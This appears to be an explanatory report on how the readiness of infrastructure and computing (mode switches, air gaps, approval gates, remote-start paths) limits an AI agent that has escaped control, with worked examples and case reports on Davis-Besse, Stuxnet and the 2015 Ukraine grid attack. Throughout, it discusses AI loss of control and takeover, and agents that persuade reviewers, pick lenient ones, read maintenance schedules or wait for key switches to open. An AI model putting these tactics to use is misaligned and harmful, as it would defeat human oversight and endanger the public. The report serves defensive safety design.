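# How the readiness state of infrastructure shapes an AI loss-of-control incident

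## Readiness states, industrial control and loss of control explained

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Many models have a mode switch on the front, a key or selector that locks or unlocks the controller's program. If the switch on a PLC running a waterworks pump is in the remote position, an engineer across town can rewrite the program while the pump is running, or halt the program. In the run position, the pump works the same way, but the controller rejects the engineer's changes until somebody turns the switch by hand. The same would be true for an AI system that had gained access to the engineer's computer and password.

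A system's readiness state is how close it is to acting on a command at a given moment. This matters for AI safety because an AI system outside human control can use only equipment that is switched on, connected and set to take its commands, or that it can bring into that condition in time. People trying to stop the AI system are similarly limited to equipment that is ready or that they can make ready in time.

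The manufacturer's documents show that Run mode gives only partial protection. Rockwell Automation's *Controller Operation Modes*, a manual page from a large maker of PLCs, lists what each mode permits. In Run mode, programming software cannot edit the project (the file that holds the controller's program and settings), load a new one or change the mode. In Remote Run, it can edit the project and change the mode. But a controller in Run mode still exchanges data with other controllers, so a wrong value from elsewhere in the plant can reach the pump's program. According to Rockwell Automation's *Requirements for Use Control*, the run position also does not prevent an update to the controller's security policy, and such an update can disrupt a running system.

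In program mode, a controller stops executing its program and puts its outputs into a preset state, but it accepts new projects. It can therefore be easier to tamper with than a controller that is running its program. Rockwell Automation warns users not to treat program mode as an emergency stop.

### Five readiness states

Five states cover most cases. They differ in who or what can move a system out of them.

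| State | Condition | Who or what can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Running | On, connected and working; takes commands now | Any person or program with authority to command it |
| Idle | Powered and connected but doing no work; still takes commands | The next valid command, with nobody present |
| Powered down | Off; takes no commands | A person at the power switch, or any system that controls the power supply or remote start-up |
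| Air-gapped | No network connection to outside systems; may be working normally inside | A person who connects a cable or carries data across |
| Human-gated | Acts only after a person approves or makes a physical change | The person who holds the approval or the key |

Powered-down, air-gapped and human-gated systems are dormant, meaning that an outsider cannot make them act until someone or something changes their state. Idle systems are not dormant in this sense. An idle server in a data centre, for example, starts work on the next instruction it receives.

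The labels can mislead, since an air-gapped plant may be running at full output and is dormant only to those outside the gap. A powered-down server often has a small management processor that stays on and can start the machine over the network, so the server is closer to idle than to off. One device can also be in two states at once, depending on the command. When the pump controller's switch is in the run position, the controller is running for data from other controllers but human-gated for changes to its program, because, as Rockwell Automation's *Change the Operation Mode* explains, a person must physically move the switch. Some equipment has a software key switch, which is a weaker safeguard because turning it need not involve a visit to the site. *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert from the FBI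 and the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives advice on both physical and software switches.

A system's wake path is the set of steps that take it from dormant to active, together with the authority each step needs. The pump controller's program has a short wake path, but it requires an authorised person to go to the pump station and use a key. An agent's reachable set is everything it can command now or can wake within a stated time, so the set depends on the time chosen. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to move the switch out of the run position only while updating a controller and to return it immediately afterwards. The controller's program may therefore be outside an agent's reachable set for the next hour but inside it for the next month, if an update is due and the agent still has its connection. Standing access, meaning connections and permissions that stay in force when nobody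 is using them, would let an agent wait for that update.

### From an office computer to a valve

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or move physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC) compares the reading with a target (the set point) and calculates a correction. An actuator (a valve, breaker, switch or motor) makes the correction, and the sensor measures again. Loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, usually without anyone intervening.

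Operators watch the process and adjust set points on screens called human-machine interfaces. When the equipment is spread across many sites, as in water and electricity supply, a central control server collects readings from the PLCs at fixed intervals (NIST's examples are 5 and 60 seconds) and sends out new set points. Engineers load programs into the PLCs from a separate workstation.

A harmful command to a valve can be a changed set point or a changed program. A changed set point makes the existing program aim for a different level, and the controller will normally accept it unless engineers have blocked outside software from changing that value. A changed program alters how the controller handles every later reading and command, including its alarms. The mode switch guards against program changes but does little to prevent set point changes, so a controller described as locked may still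 accept a harmful set point.

Many operators arrange their networks by the Purdue model, which sorts industrial systems into numbered levels. Sensors and actuators are at Level 0, PLCs at Level 1, control servers and operator screens at Level 2, site-wide operations at Level 3, and the company's office networks at Levels 4 and 5. A buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone, commonly separates the office from the plant. NIST recommends firewall rules that let each level communicate only with its neighbours, so that an office computer at Level 4 has no direct connection to Levels 2, 1 or 0. Under those rules, a command from the office must pass through the buffer, a machine in site operations, a control server or engineering workstation, and the PLC before it can open a breaker. Every machine on the route has to be on, connected and configured to pass the command along. Operators can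 also install a one-way gateway, which lets readings leave the plant but blocks incoming commands.

Real networks are often less strictly separated than the diagram shows. NIST notes that field sites frequently have their own remote access, over a modem or a wide-area connection, so that technicians can diagnose and repair equipment from a distance. The attackers who disrupted US water systems in July 2026 bypassed the office network and targeted controllers exposed to the internet.

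Refineries, chemical plants and other sites where a fault could cause an explosion or a toxic release have a safety controller alongside the ordinary one. It is part of a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset limit. This system is often fully independent, so it can shut the process down even if the PLC has failed or is following bad instructions. Designers used to air-gap it from the rest of the control system. Some newer designs connect the two, which lets operators see safety data on their ordinary screens but also creates a path an intruder could use to reach the safety system.

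A safety controller has to be running when something goes wrong, so it can't be kept fully dormant. Operators can restrict only changes to its program, for example by requiring someone to turn a key first. *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure*, an article by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that in 2017 intruders compromised a Triconex safety controller whose key was in the program position, which allowed changes, and that the attack would have failed if the key had been in the run position.

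### Degrees of loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by an international group of experts, defines loss of control as scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. Ordinary cases of AI doing something unintended fall outside this definition. The report focuses on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, rather than the passive kind, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control lapses. Active loss of control would require AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that offers access and opportunity. The readiness state of infrastructure is part of that environment.

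Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, use a graded version, alongside a framework of deployment context, affordances and permissions for reducing the risk. They sort events by severity, meaning how many people an event harms and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how difficult the harm is to interrupt:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
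- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as with human extinction.

Deviation ends at roughly $1.4 billion of economic damage. Stix and colleagues took this figure from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation. They do not present their boundaries as exact. A more serious weakness is that they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so their chart cannot separate a large but brief disaster from an equally large one that is hard to stop. This matters for readiness because a blackout that ends when crews close the breakers by hand differs from one that drags on mainly in its persistence.

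Whether an event counts as a loss-of-control incident depends on the definition. Stix and colleagues discuss a coding AI that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which arguably covers this case. The international report's definition does not, because regaining control was simple. The event would be a deviation on the Apollo scale. The 2025 edition of the international report required "no clear path to regaining control", which left unclear whether cases with a very expensive recovery qualified. The 2026 wording includes them, so it covers strict loss of control and at least the costlier part of bounded loss of control.

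*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) builds on the difference between scenarios where recovery is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". The first kind calls for a response plan. A response plan can't help once recovery is impossible, so those scenarios have to be addressed beforehand, partly by changing physical infrastructure so that recovery stays possible.

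The existing evidence concerns deviations and experimental signs of the abilities that a worse event would require. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. It rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. No study gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real deployment, and the two studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the evidence as concerning component capabilities, not as showing that current systems can cause full loss of control.

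Such judgements go out of date quickly. Uuk and colleagues reviewed studies of systems available up to mid-2025, which they already consider a generation behind the frontier. At the severe end of the scale there are only scenarios. Those whose cost Stix and colleagues could estimate start at about $30 billion, far more than the cost of a wiped database.

Much of the available evidence on physical equipment comes from intrusions by people. It applies to AI in one respect, because a programmable logic controller (PLC) acts on a valid command whether a person or a program wrote it. The evidence cannot show whether an AI system would find a way to reach the controller, or would tend to use it.

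### Readiness and security hardening

Hardening means making a system more difficult to misuse, through software patches, strong passwords and user permissions. Readiness is separate from hardening. A fully patched control server with an administrator logged in will still carry out a harmful instruction from that account, whereas a controller that is powered off can't carry out any instruction, even if it is unpatched. Rockwell Automation accordingly lists the position of the mode switch as a separate security measure from passwords and permissions.

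The distinction matters in practice because hardening is slow in OT. The vendor and the user both need to test an update thoroughly, and NIST notes that the owner must then schedule an outage days or weeks ahead. Equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer than anyone supplies patches for it. Turning a switch takes seconds once someone is there to do it, but it doesn't repair anything. The FBI and EPA tell operators to check the loaded project before switching to run, because the switch locks in whatever program is there, including one that an intruder has altered.

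The effects of any incident therefore depend on both what a misbehaving AI could reach and what people could still use to respond. A measure that restricts the AI can also hinder the response. For example, if a pump controller can only be reprogrammed on site, an AI system cannot change its program remotely, but the utility's engineers also have to travel there to repair it. The FBI and EPA found that the extent of the damage in the July 2026 attacks on water utilities depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation, which means running the equipment by hand without its remote or automatic controls. Manual operation requires trained people at the site, and NIST warns that some OT equipment is isolated and takes considerable travel to reach.

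## The theoretical case: how a system's state limits what an AI can reach

Let R(t) be the set of systems that an AI agent can command at time t. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) uses the word "domain" for the same idea, the set of objects that a user or program can currently access directly. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) calls it "control" and defines it as the actions an agent can execute with its current permissions, tools, physical access and institutional authority.

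Over a horizon of H hours, the reachable set R(t, H) also includes every dormant system whose wake path the agent can complete. The steps must take no more than H hours in total, and the agent must have the authority for each step or acquire it on the way. Dormancy therefore protects a system only when its wake path is slow or requires something the agent lacks.

How slow a wake path must be to obstruct the agent depends on the people responding, because H is in effect the time they take to notice the incident and cut off the agent's access. If that takes them 2 hours, a 5-minute wake path is no obstacle.

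Authority is harder to assess than time, since an agent without permission may be able to get it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user, O'Hara, and a file, X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever read X, an auditor has to check whether O'Hara has access, can change the list of people with access, can change who controls that list, and so on. An audit that stops after the first check describes R(t) but misses the rest of R(t, H).

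An agent can also wait for an opening instead of creating one. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that an attacker who cannot defeat a mechanism by systematic effort may wait for a hardware failure, and that the length of this wait is very difficult to estimate. Maintenance visits are more predictable because they are scheduled.

### A worked example: 100 pump controllers

This example uses an invented utility with 100 pump controllers. Forty accept program changes over the network, and 50 accept them only after someone turns a key on site. The other 10 are off, but anyone with the utility's engineering access can start them remotely in 5 minutes, after which they accept changes too.

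An agent that gains this access can reprogram 40 controllers immediately, 50 after 5 minutes, and still only about 50 after 2 hours. Being switched off protects 10 controllers for 5 minutes, while the keys still protect nearly all of the remaining 50 after 2 hours.

A key switch protects its controller except while staff have the switch open. Suppose staff open each switch for 1 hour in every 730-hour month to install an update, at a regular time that the agent cannot predict. A 2-hour incident overlaps with any update that starts between 1 hour before the incident begins and the time it ends, a span of 3 hours. Each switch therefore has a 3 in 730 chance of being open at some point during the incident, and the expected number of open switches among the 50 is 50 × 3/730, or about 0.2. In general, if staff open each of N switches for w hours in every T hours, the expected number open at some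 point during an H-hour incident is N × (w + H)/T, up to a maximum of N.

| How long the agent keeps its access | Accept remote changes | Started remotely | Key switches met open (average) | Total in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A moment | 40 | 0 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 10 | 0.2 | 50 |
| 1 day | 40 | 10 | 1.7 | 52 |
| 1 week | 40 | 10 | 11.6 | 62 |
| 1 month | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |

The keys only delay an agent that stays for a month. Ending standing access sooner helps far more than shortening the hour-long update. If staff halve the time each key is turned, the expected number of turned keys an agent meets in 2 hours falls only from 0.21 to 0.17, and an agent that waits a month still meets all 50. Updating every three months instead cuts the 2-hour number to 0.07 and the month-long number to about 17, but leaves known software flaws unrepaired for longer.

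The average number of open switches doesn't show how likely it is that many are open at once. If the 50 updates happen at unrelated times, an agent in a 2-hour incident has about a 19% chance of finding at least one switch open and almost no chance of finding many. If the utility sends out 50 technicians to update everything in the same hour, the average is still 0.2, but the agent has a 0.4% chance of finding all 50 switches open and otherwise finds none. A utility that can withstand the loss of one pump but not 50 should therefore spread its updates out.

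The example also assumes that the agent does not know the maintenance schedule. An agent that can read the schedule needs access only during the right hour, so it could do in a short incident what would otherwise take a month of waiting. Luuk treats this kind of knowledge as something to restrict, alongside control. Saltzer and Schroeder warn against relying on secrecy about how a mechanism works, because a widely used design will not stay secret. A utility can follow both pieces of advice by assuming that everyone knows how a key switch works and keeping the schedule confidential.

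### What repeated requests do to a human gate

Many wake paths pass through a person who reads a request and approves or refuses it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests and that each mistake is independent. The chance that the reviewer refuses all of ten harmful requests is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so the agent has about a 40% chance of getting at least one approved. With 50 requests, that chance rises to about 92%.

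Real mistakes are seldom independent. A reviewer who finds a false story convincing will probably find it convincing again, and two reviewers with the same training and the same screen may overlook the same thing. Correlation across requests works in the defenders' favour, while correlation across reviewers works against them:

| Arrangement (each reviewer wrongly approves 5%) | Chance that at least one of ten harmful requests passes |
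|---|---|
| One reviewer, independent mistakes | 40% |
| One reviewer who gives all ten requests the same answer | 5% |
| Two reviewers who must both approve, independent mistakes | 2.5% |
| Two reviewers who must both approve and always make the same mistakes | 40% |

A second reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the first adds nothing. This is a particular concern with AI reviewers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, warned that agents sharing one underlying model can fail together, and that the total risk of a large deployment may then be orders of magnitude higher than the risk per agent. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent it checks could be close to the bottom row of the table.

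An average error rate can also hide one weak reviewer. Suppose nine reviewers out of ten wrongly approve 1% of harmful requests and the tenth approves 41%, which still averages 5%. If the utility assigns all ten of the agent's requests to one reviewer chosen at random, the agent's chance of at least one approval is about 19%. If the agent knows which reviewer is lenient and can choose that one, its chance is above 99%. Random assignment takes little effort and prevents the agent from choosing its reviewer.

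Another common objection to human gates is that people react too slowly. *Governable AI* (2025) compares a processor core, which executes billions of instructions per second, with a person, who needs at least 100 milliseconds to begin a physical action. It concludes that protection against high-risk AI has to work without human intervention in real time. The comparison is decisive where the agent acts unless somebody stops it. But if a system stays dormant until a person acts, a slow answer leaves it dormant. Slow reviews also lead colleagues waiting for approvals to press for quicker ones or for a way round the gate.

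### Wake paths for computing capacity

A pump controller with a key switch has to be turned on at the switch, but a computer that is off can often be turned on remotely.

The small processor that can start a powered-down server over the network is usually called a baseboard management controller. It draws standby power whenever the server is plugged in, and administrators can also use it to stop or reinstall the server remotely. Many office computers have a simpler arrangement in which the network card stays on and starts the machine when it receives a particular message. This usually needs no password, but it generally works only from within the same local network. Cutting the power to a whole rack does not necessarily prevent a remote start, since many data-centre power strips can themselves be switched on and off over the network.

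To control a server it has started, the agent still needs an account on that server or the ability to install software there. The management controller is especially sensitive because it can provide both.

A cloud customer's reserve capacity is permission to start virtual machines, rather than a set of powered-down machines. The provider's physical servers are already running, and a virtual machine is created when someone with valid credentials requests it. How ready this reserve is depends on the customer's account. Some accounts also add machines automatically when demand rises, so an AI agent that can generate work may cause new machines to start without requesting them.

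| Capacity | What stays on | What an agent needs | What makes it dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered-down server | Management controller | Access to the management network, and a password | A breaker opened by hand, or an unplugged cable |
| Powered-down office computer | Network card | A position on the same local network | Remote start disabled, or an unplugged cable |
| Unused cloud capacity | The provider's servers | Valid credentials and enough quota | No standing credentials, or a quota of zero that only a person can raise |

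Stix and colleagues cite access to cloud accounts and credentials as an example of an opportunity that lets an AI system allocate resources to itself or increase its own privileges. Luuk groups changes to cloud systems that require only credentials with machine-speed financial transfers, because the agent can act as soon as it obtains control, before anyone takes countermeasures. Luuk contrasts these with actions that require physical keys or approval from several people. So switching off idle servers to save electricity does little to limit an agent that holds administrator credentials.

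### Closed by default and open for a limited time

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is that a system should deny access by default, and its designer should specify when to allow it. They argue that this makes mistakes easier to catch. A faulty rule for granting access tends to refuse a legitimate user, who complains, and somebody repairs it. If the rules instead specify when to exclude people, a mistake tends to let the wrong person in, and nobody may notice.

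The same reasoning applies to mode switches. If a technician leaves a controller in the run position by mistake, the next engineer who tries to load an update finds out immediately. But if the technician leaves it in the remote position, the error can last for years because the pump works normally.

A default of "off" can be unsafe for physical equipment, since blocking every command to a pump also blocks those of an operator trying to prevent a flood. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people inside leave in an emergency without letting outsiders in. An equivalent pump controller would require a key to load a new program but always accept a local command to stop.

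Under least privilege, another of the 1975 principles, every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits how much is in R(t). Temporary access also limits how long privileges last, which addresses the agent that waits. Saltzer and Schroeder already described passwords with an expiry date or a fixed number of uses, and files that open only during office hours. In the pump example, if the agent's login expired after 2 hours and the agent could not renew it, the expected number of open key switches would stay at 0.2, however long the agent was willing to wait.

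None of this stops an agent that persuades an authorised person to grant access, because the request then carries valid authorisation and passes every check. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend separation of privilege, which requires two keys held by different people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient". They cite bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as existing uses. Separation works only if deceiving one keyholder does not make it much easier to deceive the other, as the table of reviewers above shows.

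Temporary access limits the damage from a successful deception, because the permission expires even if nobody notices it. It does not undo what the agent did in the meantime, so a program the agent altered in a pump controller stays altered after the access ends.

### What a delay is worth

Luuk has tried to quantify how much approval delays hold back a more intelligent agent. The simulation uses an NK landscape, a mathematical model of a search problem in which the value of each choice depends on other choices. An agent tests one option after another and keeps those that improve its position. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1, the probability that the agent picks the best available option instead of choosing at random. If a fraction r of the options is productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

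π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r.

One agent's speed advantage over another is the ratio of their π values. This advantage is greatest when productive options are very rare, where it approaches the ratio of their β values. An agent with β = 0.9 can therefore be at most 9 times as fast as one with β = 0.1.

Luuk then made 10 of the 100 steps wait for authorisation. In the scenario with fast, purely digital tests, the advantage of the 0.9 agent over the 0.1 agent fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because the wait adds the same time for both agents. If one agent needs 9 hours of searching and another needs 1, for example, a compulsory 4-hour wait raises their totals to 13 hours and 5, and a ninefold advantage becomes 2.6-fold.

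This result offers operators limited reassurance. The more intelligent agent still finishes first, and whether people can respond depends on how many hours pass, not on how much faster one agent is than another. The simulation also assumes that no agent can shorten the wait, which the persuasion objection disputes. Luuk describes it as an illustration of the theory, not an empirical model of deployed AI. It does support the narrower point that intelligence saves time on searching, so a delay that searching cannot shorten affects a clever agent as much as a simple one.

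Whether a few hours matter depends on the equipment. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow used two properties to explain why some industries have disasters that no single fault accounts for. The first is complexity, which means that parts interact in ways operators do not expect and cannot see at the time. The second is tight coupling, which means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and no opportunity to pause. Where a system has both, a small failure can spread before anyone understands it. Stix and colleagues use the same two features, high complexity and limited time to respond, to identify settings where an AI malfunction is likely to cascade.

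Dormancy can loosen the coupling. If the pumps fill a tank that holds a day's water, and most of their controllers need a key, operators have about a day to find the problem before the taps run dry. An electricity grid must balance supply and demand continuously, so an agent that can already command enough breakers may cause damage before the state of the others matters. Dormancy can also tighten the coupling, because equipment that is off and slow to start cannot provide slack when something else fails.

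Perrow's account reveals a weakness in the pump calculation. The figure of 0.2 open switches holds only if the updates are unrelated to the incident. When 40 pumps start malfunctioning, engineers will drive out to the others and may turn the keys to inspect or reload the programs. The agent then doesn't need to persuade anyone, because the emergency gives them a legitimate reason to open the switches. If crews open half of the 50 locked controllers while the agent still has its connection, its reach rises from 50 to 75 controllers. Crews should therefore cut the agent's connection before anyone turns a key.

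### Apollo's framework and the limits of restriction

The framework that Stix and colleagues developed at Apollo Research turns these ideas into questions for whoever is deploying an AI system. They chose to work on the system's surroundings because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could cause loss of control, or at what level. The framework has three parts:

- Deployment context is the combination of a setting and a use. An AI that transcribes archived military documents and one that helps select military targets work in the same setting but carry very different risks.
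- Affordances are the resources and opportunities the system has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection or the ability to run code.
- Permissions are the actions it has authorisation to take with those affordances. An AI may be able to open a social media site and read it, yet have no permission to post.

In this report's terms, affordances and permissions together determine R(t), and the deployment context determines how much harm results from what R(t) contains. Stix and colleagues advise granting only the affordances and permissions a task needs and reviewing that decision at set intervals. They would refuse deployment for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits or safeguards.

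They define a "state of vulnerability" as a condition in which a sufficiently capable AI has enough access to cause loss of control once something goes wrong, or has the means to acquire that access. A society could therefore be in this state while every dangerous system is dormant, if the wake paths are short enough.

Stix and colleagues expect society to reach that state eventually, because restrictions make AI less useful and competition will erode them. They then argue that loss of control would probably follow, since no one can guarantee that an AI system will never malfunction. That inference assumes unlimited time. A failure with a 1% chance each year is likely within a century but unlikely within a decade, and they don't estimate the yearly chance. Dormancy matters here because, even if it cannot prevent malfunctions, it can reduce the hours during which a malfunctioning AI system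 could reach dangerous equipment.

Stix and colleagues concede the most about their framework's limits when they discuss persuasion. They tell deployers to plan for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more affordances and permissions, and they accept that such systems might get round the restrictions in ways nobody can now foresee. They present the framework as a way to reduce risk now and in the near future.

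A stronger version of the idea would leave an AI system no route to a catastrophic outcome. *Option control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that if none of an AI's options has a non-trivial probability of leading to a takeover, its motives no longer matter for that risk. The essay adds that much of the debate assumes removing all such options is unrealistic for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. One reason people give is that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage.

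### Physical limits that no intelligence can bypass

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have questioned that pessimism. In earlier RAND work, Geist and Moon identified limits that would constrain even a superintelligence. Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on this in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* (2025), looking for safeguards based on three kinds of limit: how much computation a problem requires, what information a message or record contains, and what it takes to move physical things. They present this as a hypothesis and do not claim that perfect defence is possible.

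The paper's main example is a secret message between two people, Alice and Bob, which an AI called AIvan tries to intercept. As AIvan gains abilities, from finding stored keys up to inventing new physics, the defenders add protection. They move the keys offline, shield the equipment from radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and used only once. Without the key, the coded text reveals nothing about the message except its length, so greater intelligence does not help AIvan decode it.

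A system's readiness state can impose similar informational and physical limits. If an engineer must enter a truly random, single-use code to wake a system, and the code exists only on paper in a safe, an agent cannot work it out by reasoning. Nor can an agent close a hand-operated breaker by command, because the breaker has no motor. In both cases the agent has to involve something outside the computer network, either a person or a mobile machine.

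Limits on computation are weaker support for this case. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the difficulty of certain mathematical problems is a poor guide to what AI can achieve in the real world, because an AI can use more resources and small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionate effects. An agent that cannot break strong encryption can look for a carelessly stored copy of the password.

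A more general objection is that people may misjudge what is physically impossible. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) compares them to a chimpanzee in a tree that feels safe from humans because it cannot predict arrows, ladders or helicopters. The chimpanzee understands gravity but wrongly assumes that climbing is the only way to reach it. Similarly, no network command can close a breaker that has no motor, but the pump behind it may still have another source of power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from one pathway, but that a claim about overall risk also requires checking the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share.

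Persuasion is the most obvious alternative route, because a person can do things for an agent that it cannot physically do itself. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to the RAND report on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that human attackers have already crossed air gaps and that manipulating people can defeat both radio shielding and encryption. It also cites the AI-box experiments, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He often succeeded, though some gatekeepers held out.

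Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and that trying it risks detection. Suppose that the reviewer in the earlier example still wrongly approves 5% of requests, but one refusal in five now leads to a report that ends the agent's access. The chance of an approval within ten requests drops from 40% to about 19%. It never rises above 21%, however many requests the agent makes, whereas without reporting a persistent agent would eventually succeed. For a human gate, a convenient way to report suspicious requests may help as much as greater care in judging them.

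Requiring several people to approve strengthens the gate further, and according to the critical reply this is the stronger part of the RAND argument. Luuk similarly concludes that more attempts at persuasion will break a weak system faster, but that one conversation or one compromised operator is not enough where an organisation separates duties and confirms approvals through an independent channel. Luuk also argues that finding a flaw, gaining the access to exploit it and acting before people respond are separate steps, and that whether an agent can complete them depends on the particular system. This answers the claim that every complex system must contain some flaw that a superintelligence would find, which, if true, would make restricting control futile and mean that only the AI's own goals mattered.

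The remaining doubt in the critical reply is whether anyone could realistically put layers of people around all the equipment an AI might misuse. The invented utility could, since having two people each spend 15 minutes checking every key-switch update would take 25 hours of staff time a month for 50 updates. At the same rate, an operator making 1,000 routine changes a day would need 500 hours of checking daily, the work of about 60 full-time reviewers, and would have to decide which changes could go ahead unchecked.

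## Case reports: cyber-physical incidents from 2003 to 2025

Six incidents between 2003 and 2025 give some idea of how much the state of equipment limits what an intruder can do. In each, people or malicious software got into the computers of a working plant or power grid. Each case report covers what state the equipment was in, what the attacker could command, what stopped or limited the harm, and how service returned.

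### Davis-Besse: a worm in a nuclear plant that was already off

In January 2003 the Slammer worm, a program that spread from server to server across the internet, infected computers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The reactor had been off for eleven months, since workers found a hole in the steel cap over its vessel, but the plant's computers were running as usual. The worm only copied itself and had no commands for plant equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2003) reported that the copying increased traffic on the site's network.

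Two monitoring systems failed: the plant's process computer and a display that shows operators the most important safety readings. The display was down for nearly five hours, according to OODA Loop (2003), a news digest. Its analog backup kept working. OODA Loop also noted that NRC rules required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have send-only links. The two failed systems did not formally count as safety equipment. CBS News reported that the NRC believed the worm had not compromised safety, partly because the plant was already shut down.

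The reactor was shut down, though not as a security measure. This lowered the stakes but did not limit which systems the worm could reach. The same computers could have failed with the reactor at full power. Operators would then have had to rely on the analog backup, and they would have found it harder to decide whether to take an infected server out of service.

The monitoring systems came back within hours. In a notice to other plants, NRC (2003) listed the changes Davis-Besse made afterwards, which included a software patch, a firewall between the plant and corporate networks, and a requirement to document every external connection. The documentation mattered because staff cannot switch off or restrict a connection they do not know about. Plant staff had believed that a firewall protected them, but a contractor had set up an unprotected connection, which OODA Loop identified as the worm's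 way in.

### Stuxnet: instructions carried across an air gap

The control network at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, had no connection to the internet. Malware called Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, got in on removable drives. To an outsider the plant was dormant, but its wake path was short because people habitually carried in files on such drives. Inside the plant, thousands of centrifuges (the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium) were running at whatever speed their controllers set.

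Stuxnet could change the centrifuges' speeds while the operators' screens kept showing normal readings. Because of the air gap, its makers could not rely on live control or feedback once it was inside, so they had to build in every instruction beforehand. The air gap did not protect the centrifuges, because the attack did not depend on a live connection.

Iran replaced about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010 and continued enriching uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated from international inspectors' counts that Stuxnet may have destroyed that many. The estimate is indirect, and centrifuges of this type often broke down in ordinary use.

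The wider damage was small mainly because Stuxnet's makers had chosen a narrow target, and the readiness state of other plants had little to do with it. Copies spread to many other computers but left industrial equipment alone unless it matched the target configuration. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS (a security training institute) and E-ISAC (the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre), describes Stuxnet as arguably a surgical attack on a military target.

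### Ukraine, 2015: breakers that obeyed anyone with a login

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Everything the attackers needed was already operational: the breakers accepted remote commands, the dispatch software was running, and the companies' remote-access connections were active. The attackers had been inside the corporate networks for at least six months and held valid passwords.

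CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, attributes the switching to "multiple external humans". Whitehead, Owens and colleagues (2016), in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage*, add that operators could see the cursors moving across their screens but could not stop them. Whitehead and colleagues, engineers at a maker of grid protection equipment, reconstructed the afternoon as follows:

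- At 3:30 p.m. the attackers opened the first breaker at one company. They began on the second company a minute later and on the third at about 4 p.m.
- At 4:10 p.m. operators at one company disabled an administrator account that the attackers were using. The attackers carried on from another.
- Operators then shut down their whole control system, and after that the remote-access connection. The attack had lasted about 60 minutes.

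One company disabled remote access during the attack, but only in time to save a single substation. The other companies cut the connection after losing power. In terms of the reachable set, the response time was about an hour, and the attackers could reach nearly everything they wanted in the first few minutes.

Shutting down the control system cut off the attackers but also left the operators without remote control, so technicians drove to the substations and operated the equipment by hand. The outages lasted up to six hours, and the companies lost more than 130 megawatts of load. SEJ (2016), a digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quoted a press investigation that credited manual controls left over from the Soviet era. Restoring power would have been harder on a grid that had removed such controls or whose crews had lost the skill to use them.

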